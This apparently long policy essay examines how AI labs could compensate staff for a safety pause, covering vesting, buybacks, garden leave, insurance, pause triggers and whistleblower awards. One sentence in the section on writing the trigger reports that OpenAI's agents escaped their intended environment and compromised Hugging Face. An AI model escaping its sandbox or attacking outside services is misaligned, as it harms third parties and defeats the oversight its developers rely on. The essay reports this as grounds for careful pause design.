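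For people who remained unhappy, the post recommended paid time off, possibly for several years. At the illustrative salary of $400,000, three years of leave for 500 researchers would cost $600 million before any equity. Some advocates want a slowdown at least that long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risks very small would take many years, whereas Amodei still considered stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable.

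The post's other two remedies were agreements between companies to pause together and a culture that treats small personal sacrifices for safety as virtuous. Commenters added that labs should pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value in a pause, and should consider buying back the shares staff already own.

### What the contract would have to cover

A lab that promised to continue pay and vesting would need to write the promise into employment contracts and share agreements before a pause. The simplest clause would guarantee salary throughout the pause, or for a stated minimum such as 12 months, and rule out layoffs caused by the pause. Protection from layoffs matters because a layoff would raise the illustrative employee's loss from $960,000 to $1.68 million.

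Under the vesting clause, shares would keep vesting with time, whatever work the employee was doing. The clause would also have to cover shares that vest only when the company meets a target, since a pause could make a target such as a product launch impossible. New staff need protection if the company has a cliff. With a 12-month cliff, someone laid off after 11 months would get no shares. OpenAI has abolished its cliff, so its new hires no longer face this risk.

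The policy should also cover people already on leave when a pause starts. Someone on paid parental or medical leave should keep vesting like everyone else. Someone on unpaid leave whose vesting has stopped could start vesting again on their planned return date. Otherwise, an employee caring for a relative might lose a year of shares because the pause left them no job to return to.

The lab must also decide whether people on pause leave get the same package as colleagues in pause roles. If they do, many may prefer leave. If leave pays less, staff with no suitable role lose money through no fault of their own. The lab could offer leave on full pay only to people it cannot place, and let others take it on reduced pay.

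Staff on work visas have more to fear from a layoff. In the United States, many skilled workers hold an H-1B visa, which depends on a sponsoring employer. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal for a work stoppage by lab staff, pointed out that H-1B holders who lose their job have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A guarantee of continued employment is therefore worth more to them than an equal sum in severance pay. US rules already require employers to keep paying H-1B workers when there is no work for them. Because the visa is for a particular job, a pause role would be safer than several years of leave, but a very different role might require a new filing.

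Finally, the contract would cover staff who leave for a rival. It can stop their salary and vesting from the day they leave, since both depend on employment. Preventing the move is much harder, especially in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based and almost all noncompete agreements are unenforceable.

### How much continued vesting recovers

Continued vesting protects the number of shares an employee receives but not their price. The illustrative grant of $2.4 million is 20,000 shares at $120 each, of which 5,000 vest each year. If the lab stops vesting during a one-year pause and its share price falls 40% to $72, the employee loses $1.32 million. Letting the 5,000 forfeited shares vest would recover $360,000 of that loss, or 27%.

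In the earlier formula, continued vesting recovers (1 − d)F, where d is the fractional fall in the share price and F is the pre-pause value of the shares the employee would otherwise forfeit. The remaining loss is d(S + U), the fall in value of everything the employee holds. Continued vesting therefore offsets most of the employee's loss when the share price falls a little, but very little of it when the price falls a lot.

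| Fall in share price | Loss if a year's vesting stops | Recovered by continued vesting | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $780,000 | $540,000 | $240,000 |
| 40% | $1,320,000 | $360,000 | $960,000 |
| 70% | $1,860,000 | $180,000 | $1,680,000 |

The value of continued vesting also depends on how long the pause lasts. If a two-year pause would otherwise cost the employee the whole unvested half of the grant, continued vesting would recover $720,000 of a $1.68 million loss. The grant would run out after two years, leaving the employee with only salary, or 40% of the $1 million a year that salary and vesting were worth before the pause. A lab that wanted to keep people for longer would have to issue new grants.

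The promise costs the lab little cash, because it gives staff shares it had already agreed to give them. It is therefore a sensible minimum, even though it leaves the illustrative employee $960,000 worse off.

### Top-ups and buybacks

A lab could cover the remaining loss with a top-up, a cash payment equal to the fall in the value of each employee's shares. For 4,000 staff, roughly OpenAI's headcount in 2025, all in the illustrative employee's position, this would cost 4,000 × $960,000, or $3.84 billion. Or the lab could buy all their shares, vested and unvested, at the pre-pause price for 4,000 × $2.4 million, or $9.6 billion.

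The buyback costs two and a half times as much up front, but the lab gets shares worth $5.76 billion at the lower price, so its net cost is the same $3.84 billion. The important differences are how much cash the lab needs at the start and who bears later changes in the share price.

If the price returns to its old level after the pause, an employee who got a top-up has shares worth $2.4 million again and keeps the $960,000, so the pause has made them richer. An employee who sold in a buyback has $2.4 million in cash, and the lab has recovered its money. If the price instead ends up 70% below its old level, the employee with the top-up has $1.68 million in cash and shares, which is $720,000 less than the shares were worth at the old price. The one who sold still has $2.4 million, but the lab's loss on the buyback grows to $6.72 billion.

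Both designs work better if the lab pays in instalments. The example employee's monthly batch of shares was worth $50,000 before the pause and is worth $30,000 after a 40% fall. The lab could add $20,000 in cash each month and reduce that payment if the share price recovered, which would avoid overpaying for the unvested half.

In a buyback, the lab could pay $4.8 billion for vested shares at once and spread the other $4.8 billion over the two years in which the remaining shares would have vested. If the lab wanted to retain staff, paying for unvested shares immediately would be a mistake, because employees would then have no financial reason to stay.

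The cost rises quickly with headcount. OpenAI had about 10,500 employees on LinkedIn in July 2026, according to a count thezvi quoted. If each had the illustrative grant, the top-up would cost about $10 billion and the buyback about $25 billion. Covering only 500 capabilities researchers would cut these figures to $480 million and $1.2 billion, but the lab would then have to explain to everyone else why it compensated only the people who built the risky model.

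Outside shareholders might also object to a buyback open only to staff. At $120 for a share trading at $72, the lab would be paying staff two-thirds more than the market price. Shareholders would be less likely to object if the lab had disclosed the promise before they invested. Separately, a paused lab might not have the money for the buyback.

### Garden leave in finance

Banks and hedge funds have long used garden leave, under which an employee who resigns must give notice, usually of 30 to 90 days, and stays on the payroll without duties until it ends. *Garden Leave Provisions in Employment Agreements* (Steinmeyer and Rasnick, 2024) explains that because the person is still an employee, they owe the firm loyalty and cannot join a competitor. The periods rarely exceed six months. The practice came to New York from London and is still uncommon in the United States outside finance.

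Many funds also use non-competes, which bar people from joining rivals after their employment ends. eFinancialCareers' *Citadel's new 21 month non-competes are not even the longest* reported that the hedge fund Citadel had imposed 21-month non-competes on some portfolio managers and already used 24-month ones for senior managers. One headhunter considered 18 to 24 months standard for quants, the mathematicians and programmers who design trading strategies. Firms often pay people during these periods, subject to conditions. The trading firm Jane Street has never used non-competes.

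AI has its own precedent. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing non-competes of six to 12 months on some researchers. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that some senior researchers faced a full year of paid leave. Critics said the clauses stifled talent and might push researchers abroad. Pay alone evidently doesn't make idleness acceptable to everyone in a field that changes so fast.

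Finance provides good evidence that firms can afford paid leave and that many employees accept it. Peter Steinmeyer, a lawyer who advises financial firms, told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that few people go to court over garden leave because they think it is fair. Finance is weaker evidence that a lab could keep staff who want to leave. According to Steinmeyer and Rasnick, US courts have often refused to order someone to stay in a job, although some have barred a person from competing during the notice period.

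An Oregon case shows how little a garden leave clause may achieve. A court temporarily barred an insurance broker from working for a new employer during 60 days of garden leave. A later ruling held that the broker could resign at any time and that the duty of loyalty ended on the day of resignation, though leaving without notice broke the contract.

Courts also look at how long the restriction lasts and what it protects. One court cut a cosmetics executive's paid non-compete from 12 months to five. Another refused to stop a research scientist from joining a competitor during a paid year out, because a separate order already protected the company's secrets. An AI researcher could make a similar argument.

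Staff on garden leave usually get their salary but may lose bonuses, and people who earn much of their income in bonuses may argue that salary alone is inadequate. This complaint would be strong for the illustrative lab employee, who receives 60% of annual pay in shares. Massachusetts law allows an employer to support a non-compete by paying at least half of base salary. For this employee, the minimum would be $200,000 a year, a fifth of normal pay.

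A pause contract has an advantage over garden leave because it applies to people who haven't resigned. In California, a lab would do better to make staying attractive than to threaten people who leave, and continued vesting does that as long as the unvested shares are still worth a lot.

### Why labs can't simply agree not to hire each other's staff

If the labs tried to solve the retention problem by promising not to recruit from any lab that pauses, they would probably break US antitrust law, because the promise would remove the rival offers that push up pay. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call each other's employees, and the companies settled. Four of them later agreed to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit by staff.

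A safety motive probably would not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court asked whether the ban restricted competition and left it to Congress to decide whether safety justified an exception.

Courts are more tolerant of a hiring restriction that a lawful joint project needs. Labs might argue that a coordinated pause is such a project, but an agreement among competitors to stop releasing products raises its own antitrust questions. Legislation that authorised the pause could also authorise a temporary hiring restriction. Without such legislation, each lab would have to decide independently whether to recruit from a paused rival.

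Even a restriction that one company imposes on its own staff can face an antitrust challenge. Steinmeyer and Rasnick describe a Florida case in which a federal court allowed a claim to proceed that a bank's garden-leave policy violated state antitrust law. The parties settled before the court decided the claim.

### A work stoppage by staff

Continued pay would normally depend on the lab declaring a pause, but staff could also stop work without their employer's consent. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed this kind of stoppage. Each participant would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. The proposal left K and N open and listed seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

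Participants could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or turn up and work only on safety. A survey would first find out whether any version of the pledge was acceptable. A website would then verify where people worked, keep their names secret until enough had signed, and publish running totals for each lab without naming the lab. The idea came partly from biologists who voluntarily stopped their research on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

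The proposal listed mostly financial and legal barriers. Participants could lose their jobs, and some could not go several months without income. About two-thirds of top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, according to a tracker the proposal cited, and those on an H-1B would face the 60-day limit if dismissed. Chinese staff might also face government scrutiny. Others might refuse because they doubted that the stoppage would work. The proposal identified no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

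For the illustrative employee, six months of unpaid leave would cost $200,000 in salary and $300,000 of vesting, even if the share price didn't move. Dismissal would cost the whole unvested half, worth $1.2 million. A lab could remove much of this barrier by letting staff take limited leave on grounds of conscience while keeping their jobs and vesting. Few labs are likely to offer this unprompted, because they would be paying for a protest against their own work. An outside fund could replace salaries instead. If 100 people at each of the seven labs took part for six months, replacing $200,000 each would cost $140 million.

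A commenter on the proposal estimated that the labs least likely to join were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would need their staff to take part too. The author replied that labs still needed their researchers, but accepted that the period in which a walkout could have a major effect might be ending.

### Ways to game continued pay

A lab could avoid the cost by laying people off before it declared a pause. The employee in the example would then lose a further $720,000 in post-pause shares, as well as salary. A look-back clause would give the same rights to anyone laid off in the six months before the pause. Contracts that protect executives in a takeover often include a similar rule.

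Relabelling is harder to prevent, because if pay depends on moving to safety research, everyone has a reason to call their project safety research and the lab has a reason to agree. One commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* noted that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because many safety improvements also make models more capable. Limits on the computing power used for training, checked by an outside party, would be harder to evade than a list of approved project names.

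Some staff would take the money and help a competitor anyway. Hedge funds watch for this but still have trouble with it. According to eFinancialCareers, people sitting out a non-compete often take jobs at technology companies and draw two salaries, which usually breaks no rule because the new employer is not a competitor. A rival AI lab could offer a researcher a job that starts when the leave ends and get informal advice until then. Leave also gives people time to find better offers. eFinancialCareers described a trader who sat out of the market to join one fund and then went to another for four times the money. A lab can require staff to disclose outside work and stop paying those who join a rival, but it is unlikely to detect a private conversation.

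The labs' recent pauses show why the contract must also define what counts as a pause. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing particular work, but neither was stopping. OpenAI also has monitoring tools that trigger an automatic pause if staff don't resolve an alert within 30 minutes (Fortune, 2026). A contract that covered every such halt would trigger constantly, so the definition would need a minimum length, perhaps 30 days, and a minimum share of the lab's training.

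A lab might also prolong a pause that is mostly nominal. It could stop one team's project and put 500 researchers on paid leave while other teams continue training models. At about $17 million a month in salaries, this would be a cheap way to keep experienced people away from competitors. Staff would have some protection if leave were voluntary and ended automatically unless the board renewed it and published its reasons.

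Staff may also want to prolong a pause. Someone who gets full pay, full vesting and a monthly top-up for staying at home has little reason to want work to resume. The people who judge whether training can safely restart should therefore keep working on ordinary pay during the pause and receive no payment that stops when the pause ends.

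## The case for bonuses and insurance that pay out when a pause happens

Continuing pay and vesting through a pause would still leave the illustrative employee $960,000 worse off if the share price fell by 40%. A lab could promise to pay that sum only if a pause happened. If the payment is B and the pause loss is L, the employee's financial stake in a pause is B − L. The employee is indifferent if this figure is zero, loses money in a pause if it is negative, and profits from one if it is positive.

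Unlike cash pay, this promise lets staff keep their shares and the chance that those shares grow in value. It also covers vested shares, and it costs the lab nothing in a year without a pause. If the chance of a pause is 10% a year, promising $960,000 to each of 200 risk evaluators would cost an expected $19.2 million a year, compared with $30 million for a 25% premium on their cash pay.

The lab could promise staff a fixed bonus if a pause happens, or the right to sell their shares at a guaranteed price. An outside insurer could take on the risk for a yearly premium. Staff could also hedge by buying an investment that gains value when their shares lose it. Nobody appears to have published a developed proposal for any of these at an AI lab. The discussion under *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* went no further than share buybacks and pay that keeps its value, and a commenter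 on the 2024 post about cash pay suggested the related idea of windfall equity. The contract terms and sums below are therefore illustrations that no lab or insurer has tested.

### A fixed bonus

The simplest version is a clause in each employment contract that pays a stated sum when a pause begins. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* suggested that a lab tell every new employee that it plans to pause one day and that their equity might then lose much of its value. A bonus clause would add a payment to that warning.

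A bonus of $960,000 makes the illustrative employee indifferent, but the same sum would suit few colleagues.

| Employee | Value of shares | Loss if the price falls 40% | Position after a $960,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| New junior hire | $600,000 | $240,000 | $720,000 ahead |
| Illustrative employee | $2.4 million | $960,000 | Even |
| Early employee | $20 million | $8 million | $7.04 million short |

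Paying everyone 40% of their holdings would remove these differences, but nobody knows in advance how far the price will fall. The illustrative employee would end up $480,000 ahead if it fell by 20% and $720,000 short if it fell by 70%. The lab could avoid both errors by paying the measured loss instead, which would make the bonus a top-up agreed in advance.

Compensating a company's entire staff could be very expensive. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity when it listed, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is about $44 million each on average, although early staff with very large holdings probably raise the average a lot. A 40% fall in the value of that equity would cost them $93 billion in total. Bonuses covering that loss would use up about 70% of the company's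 $131 billion in cash, and it also has about $800 billion of computing commitments, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Protecting only the first $2.4 million of each person's holdings would limit the cost to $5.1 billion. But someone with $20 million in shares would still lose $7.04 million, and people with holdings that large probably include many of the senior staff with the most say over a pause.

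### A guaranteed sale price

A lab could instead give staff put options, which would let them sell their shares to the lab at a fixed price once a pause begins. If the illustrative employee can sell all 20,000 shares at $120, they receive $2.4 million whether the pause cuts the share price to $72 or to $36, so the lab doesn't have to predict how far the price will fall. Unlike in a compulsory buyback, the employee can also keep the shares if their price rises.

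The guaranteed price has to follow the market. Suppose the lab fixes it at $120 when it grants the shares, and the share price triples to $360 before a pause cuts it by 40%, to $216. The right to sell at $120 is then worthless, and an employee with 20,000 shares has lost $144 a share, or $2.88 million. Resetting the guaranteed price every quarter to the previous quarter's average share price would prevent most of that loss.

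The lab also has to limit how long staff can take to decide whether to sell. With a year to choose, the employee could keep the shares if they recovered to $150, making them worth $3 million, and otherwise sell them to the lab for $2.4 million. The employee would keep any gain without bearing the risk, and so would have a reason to want a pause. A 30-day window would remove most of that advantage. For unvested shares, the window could open as each monthly batch vests.

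At a private company, the right to sell shares would also guarantee staff a buyer. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in shares and could not sell them until after a stock market listing and lock-up. Ho thought it plausible that the company's value could halve because competing with cheap models was becoming more expensive. That would cost Ho about $350,000, and a guarantee that paid out only in a pause would not cover the loss.

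Ho's position raises the question of whether staff should keep the right after they resign. Former staff have no say in a pause, so the lab could save money by ending the right when they leave. But anyone who resigned in protest would then lose this protection as well as their unvested shares.

### Insurance from an outside company

If an insurer took on the risk, the lab would not have to find the money during a pause, but no insurer appears to sell such a policy. The price would start from the fair premium, which is the payout multiplied by the chance of paying it. At a 10% yearly chance of a pause, a policy that pays $960,000 has a fair premium of $96,000 a year. A 30% margin for the insurer's costs and profit would raise the price to $124,800.

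| Chance of a pause each year | Fair premium | Premium with a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $19,200 | $24,960 |
| 10% | $96,000 | $124,800 |
| 25% | $240,000 | $312,000 |

Few employees would pay these premiums themselves. At the 10% rate, the illustrative employee would spend 31% of a $400,000 salary on premiums each year, or $624,000 over five years without a pause. The lab would probably have to pay instead, which would cost about $25 million a year for 200 evaluators.

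Even the 30% margin is probably too low, because one pause would trigger every policy at once. Suppose an insurer sells 5,000 policies that each pay $960,000, covering unrelated events that each have a 10% chance of happening each year. It pays about 500 claims in almost every year, or $480 million, and collects $624 million in premiums. If all the policies cover the same pause, the average cost is still $480 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $4.8 billion in the year of the pause. It would need nearly eight years of premiums to cover that payout, and the pause could come in the first year.

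The insurer therefore needs a reserve, and whoever provides that money will want a return for risking it. Suppose they want 10% a year on top of what the reserve earns in safe investments. The insurer needs to hold the payout minus the premium, so the premium P on each policy has to satisfy

P = 96,000 + 0.1 × (960,000 − P)

This gives about $174,500, or 82% more than the fair premium.

Selling policies at several labs wouldn't spread the risk much, because a long pause may be most likely to happen at every lab at once. The labs are reluctant to slow down alone, and Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's listing documents that Anthropic would not do so. Insurers pass on some of their hurricane risk through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A pause bond could work the same way, and companies that might gain from a slowdown, such as the cloud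 providers whose shares rose on the Monday after Amodei's essay, would be natural buyers.

Insurers would also know less than some of their customers, because evaluators see test results months before outsiders do. If only staff who put the chance of a pause at 30% buy cover, and they are right, the fair premium is $288,000. An insurer charging $124,800 would lose an average of $163,200 a year on each policy. It would raise its price, the less worried staff would stop buying, and the remaining customers would be even more likely to claim. Health insurers face a similar spiral when only sick people buy policies.

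Covering every evaluator automatically from the date of hire would stop staff from signing up only when they expect a pause. The lab could still buy cover when it expects one, because it knows more about its own models than any insurer does and decides whether to pause. Insurers are wary of covering events that their customer controls, and California law excuses them from paying for losses that the insured person causes wilfully. A lab's insurer would probably insist on a waiting period, an exclusion for problems the lab already knew about, and a low limit on the total payout.

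### Hedges that staff buy themselves

Staff at a listed lab could in principle protect themselves by buying ordinary put options on its shares, but these would be expensive because they pay out when the share price falls for any reason. Under the standard Black–Scholes formula, a one-year option to sell at today's price costs about 31% of the shares' value, assuming a volatility (a measure of how much the share price typically moves) of 80% a year and ignoring interest. The illustrative employee would have to spend about $746,000 to cover $2.4 million of shares, nearly eight times the fair premium for cover against a pause alone.

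A prediction market could offer a narrower hedge. If traders put the chance of a pause this year at 10%, a contract that pays $1 in a pause should cost about 10 cents. The employee could spend $96,000 on 960,000 contracts and collect $960,000 if the lab paused. The market might be too small to supply that many contracts at this price.

The larger obstacle is that companies and their lawyers are trying to stop such bets. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reported that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to bar employees from betting on outcomes tied to their employer, apply trading blackout periods to prediction markets, and require people in sensitive roles to disclose their accounts. GoDaddy, a website-hosting company, had already extended its insider-trading policy to these markets.

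Staff already face limits on ordinary hedges. Listed companies in the United States must disclose whether they let staff hedge company shares, and many ban it, at least for executives. Federal law also bars directors and officers from short selling their company's shares, which is a way to bet that the price will fall. Lock-up agreements usually ban hedging as well as selling. At Anthropic, lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some not yet issued, according to MarketWatch.

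Before its listing, Anthropic also warned that any transfer of its stock, or of "any interest" in it, was void without the board's approval, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). That rule would probably have voided a private deal in which an employee promised an investor the future proceeds of their shares in exchange for cash.

Companies ban hedging because they want staff to have a stake in the share price, and a pause hedge is meant to remove that stake. A lab could keep its general ban and approve one product that pays only in a pause. It would still have to prevent insider trading. An evaluator who found a serious danger and bought put options before reporting it would be committing a crime.

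US law gives employees a partial defence against insider-trading charges if they sell through a 10b5-1 plan, a schedule of sales that they set before they have any inside information. Anthropic considered making all its staff sell this way, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. That would be very unusual. The law firm Gibson Dunn found that only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade exclusively through such plans, according to 董's Chinese-language article *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. Another lawyer said staff would lose the flexibility to trade as they wished.

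A selling plan also reduces the loss from a pause. Suppose the illustrative employee sells the $1.2 million of vested shares in equal monthly amounts over a year, and sells each new batch as it vests. After a year of steady prices, the employee holds only $600,000 of unvested shares and would lose $240,000 in the pause, compared with $960,000 at the start. This works without anyone having to define or certify a pause. However, the employee gives up any later growth on the shares they sell, and each new share grant raises the amount at risk again.

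### Windfall equity

One commenter suggested windfall equity, meaning shares that would pay out only if the company, or the world, produces AI that safely and massively improves the world. The commenter made the suggestion in a single sentence and didn't specify who would judge success or when.

Windfall equity would mainly change what staff earn when a lab makes a lot of money from AI that does serious harm, because ordinary shares would reward them for that and windfall equity wouldn't. It would make little difference to what staff earn from a catastrophe that destroys the company, since ordinary shares would be worthless too.

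Windfall equity would not make staff indifferent to a pause either. If an employee's equity would pay $10 million on success, and they put the chance of success at 30%, it is worth $3 million on average. A pause is worth an extra $1 million to them if they think it would raise that chance to 40%, but costs them $500,000 if they think it would let a careless rival take the lead and cut the chance to 25%. Their financial interest would then follow their opinion about whether a pause helps, which is arguably better than indifference.

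The result depends heavily on whether the shares pay out only when the company succeeds or when any lab does. Staff who get paid only if their own lab succeeds would still lose out if a careful competitor got ahead. If any lab's success counts, they would have little financial reason to race. But the lab would then have to pay them for a rival's success, possibly when it had little money. Staff would also have to wait many years to be paid, so windfall equity could replace only part of their pay.

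A Windfall Clause is a related promise by a whole company, in which a lab commits in advance to share any extreme profits from AI with the wider world. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analysed the clause with a mathematical model of an AI race, in which teams can move faster by skimping on safety and the chance of a disaster depends on the winner's level of safety. Sharing the prize makes skimping less tempting. When no team had a clear lead, there was often a clause that in theory guaranteed full safety and also raised every firm's expected payoff. The result concerns firms that know they are sharing the prize, so it offers only indirect support for paying individual employees when a pause happens.

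It also matters who receives a windfall. *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* criticised a version that would shift part of the profits from the company's many investors to its chief executive. An executive with that much to gain from winning the race would have even less reason to pause.

### Writing the trigger

A contract that pays "if the company pauses for safety reasons" would invite a dispute whenever a project was delayed. It needs to specify what has to stop, how much of it, for how long and why. For example, it could count a pause as having happened if, on at least 30 days out of any 90, the lab uses less than a fifth of the computing power it had planned to use for training models more capable than its best released one, unless the lab can prove that safety was not the reason.

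A lab's computing use has to be compared with what it had planned, because labs train large models in bursts. A lab that had just finished a training run might use very little computing for a month without pausing. Each lab could file its training plan with an outside party every quarter, before anyone knew whether a pause was likely.

The 30-day minimum would exclude short halts such as OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026. OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

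The payout shouldn't require the lab to stop selling products. Commenters on *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* pointed out that a lab could halt its most advanced research and still develop narrow tools, such as protein-folding software, and improve products built on its existing models. They also distinguished a pause that actually halts progress from a nominal one, in which staff continue the same research without training large models. A test based only on computing power would count the nominal pause as real, although the share price might well fall in both cases.

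A pause that only stops releases is harder to define, and a test based on training would not cover it. The contract could add a second condition, such as a finished model staying unreleased for 90 days on safety grounds. But labs hold models back for many ordinary reasons, so this condition would cause more disputes than the training test.

Paying bonuses for any pause, whatever the reason, would simplify the contract, but the lab would then owe them when it stopped training because it had run out of money or chips. It is better to presume that a pause was for safety unless the lab shows otherwise, since the lab has the records.

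A failed safety test could trigger the payout instead. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that a developer pause some of its research and development whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then be told and pause related work too, and nobody would resume until adequate precautions were in place. A failed test has a clear date, but a lab could avoid paying by choosing tests that its models were sure to pass. Staff at the other developers would also lose money because of a failure at a competitor, so a bonus scheme at any lab that joined would have to cover pauses that began elsewhere.

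Tying the bonus to a lab's own safety policy has a similar weakness, because the lab can change the policy. In its original policy, Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the company replaced that pledge in February 2026 with a "dual condition", under which it would pause only if it was at the frontier and there was a material risk of catastrophe. Staff with a bonus tied to the new policy would get nothing if Anthropic paused after falling behind its rivals.

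### Who certifies a pause

The lab could certify a pause most quickly and cheaply, but it would be deciding whether it owes the payouts. If 4,000 covered staff were in the illustrative employee's position, certifying a halt as a pause would cost the lab $3.84 billion.

The board is more independent of day-to-day management, though many directors own shares. Investors and staff may also pressure it into reversing its decisions. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, describes how Microsoft and OpenAI's workforce got the nonprofit board's 2023 firing of Altman reversed. In a dispute over bonuses, staff would be claiming money from the investors, so a board could face pressure from both sides.

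An outside evaluator could check whether a pause happened by comparing the lab's computing records with its filed plan. This takes an accountant's skills more than a safety researcher's. The evaluator should not be the organisation that tested the model, because the same people could then recommend a pause and certify that it had happened. The evaluator's fee should be the same whatever it decides.

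A regulator's order to stop would be the clearest trigger, because it is public, dated and not written by the lab. But if only an order counted, staff would get nothing for a voluntary pause, and the lab would have a reason to wait for an order before stopping. The most workable arrangement is probably to accept an order as automatic proof and have an outside accountant verify any other pause, with a deadline of about 30 days and an arbitrator for disputes.

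### How staff and leaders could exploit the payment

A fixed bonus can make a pause profitable for staff who would otherwise lose money from it. An evaluator who has already sold the vested half of the illustrative grant would lose only $480,000 in the pause, so a $960,000 bonus would leave them $480,000 ahead. If the evaluator could raise the chance of a pause by 20 percentage points by slanting a test report, doing so would be worth $96,000 to them on average.

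The lab can reduce this temptation by basing the payment on what each person holds when the pause begins. It can also pay slightly less than the full loss, as insurers do with a deductible. At 90% coverage, the illustrative employee would receive $864,000 and still lose $96,000, so nobody could profit from a false alarm. Anyone who fabricated results should lose the bonus, but people whose honest warning turned out to be wrong should keep it. Otherwise, evaluators would again have a reason to stay silent.

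The payment could also damage an evaluator's credibility, even if it only made up for a loss. Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September, told Mills that leaving before any equity vested meant having nothing to gain from a higher valuation. A colleague who stayed, raised an alarm and then got $960,000 could not make such a simple claim. Critics would mention the bonus and leave out the colleague's losses on shares. Publishing the payment formula would help, though probably not with people who wanted to dismiss the warning.

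Leaders have the opposite temptation. If a lab owes billions for a pause and nothing for a delay, they will want to call every halt a delay, and managers may postpone work in small steps so that no single step counts as a pause. If the contract required 30 consecutive days, a lab could halt training for 29, run one small job and halt it again. Counting 30 days out of any 90 would prevent this. A payment that rises gradually from the tenth day to the sixtieth would also remove the sudden jump that rewards restarting just before the deadline.

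Leaders covered by the scheme might also stage a pause to collect the payout. Suppose they stop training for 30 days at a quiet time and the share price falls by only 2%. The illustrative employee loses $48,000 and, under a fixed bonus, gains $912,000. Across 4,000 staff, shareholders would pay more than $3.6 billion for a pause that cost staff very little. A guaranteed sale price is much safer, since the right to sell at $120 is worth only $2.40 a share when the market price is $117.60. Payments based on the measured fall have the same advantage.

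That protection depends on measuring how much of a fall in the share price the pause caused, since the price can also drop for unrelated reasons. If a lab had already been paused when the Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4% in one day in November, its staff would have had a claim for losses that the pause didn't cause. The contract could subtract the fall in an index of other technology companies. In an industry-wide pause, however, news of the pause would also pull the index down, and the subtraction would remove part of what staff were owed.

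### Golden parachutes

Companies have long offered executives golden parachutes, which are large payments, often two or three times annual salary and bonus, for losing their job after a takeover. A takeover can be good for shareholders but bad for the chief executive, who may resist it to stay in the job. The parachute reduces that resistance, and a pause bonus is meant to reduce staff resistance to a pause in the same way.

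Most modern golden parachutes pay out only after two events, a change of control and then the executive's dismissal or demotion. Lawyers call this a double trigger. A lab could copy it by requiring both a certified pause and a measured loss before paying staff.

Studies suggest that golden parachutes change executives' behaviour, with side effects. Fich, Tran and Walkling examined 851 takeovers from 1999 to 2007 and found that deals were more likely to go through when the parachute mattered more to the chief executive's finances, but shareholders then got a lower price for their shares. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2014) found that companies with golden parachutes could expect higher takeover premiums, but their shares did worse than expected around the time they adopted the parachutes and afterwards. They suggested that executives protected by a parachute might work less hard or accept bad deals.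 A pause bonus set too high could likewise make leaders too willing to pause, or careless about avoiding the need for a pause.

The comparison with takeovers works best for executives, who decide on both takeovers and pauses, and is less relevant to evaluators. A takeover is much easier to verify than a pause, and it brings in a buyer who can pay the executives. In a pause, the lab has to fund the payouts from its own reduced value.

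US tax law discourages very large parachutes. If the payments reach three times an executive's average annual pay over the previous five years, the executive owes an extra 20% tax on everything above one year's average pay, and the company cannot deduct that part. The rule applies only to changes of control, so it wouldn't limit pause bonuses, but a lab could use the same three-times multiple as a cap. The illustrative employee's $960,000 is a little under one year of salary and vesting.

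### Whistleblower awards

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, pays people who report wrongdoing. Under a programme Congress created in 2010, a person whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can get 10% to 30% of the money the government collects. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

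There is good evidence that such rewards bring out information. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that, at large American companies, employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) looked at court rulings that changed whistleblowers' expected rewards under the False Claims Act, the law behind those health-care cases. When the expected reward rose, people filed more lawsuits and a larger share of them ended in a settlement, so higher rewards didn't simply attract worthless claims.

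The SEC controls false alarms by paying whistleblowers only after it has won a case and collected the money. It still received nearly 25,000 tips to sift through in fiscal year 2024, more than half of them from two people. It gave awards to 47 individuals that year.

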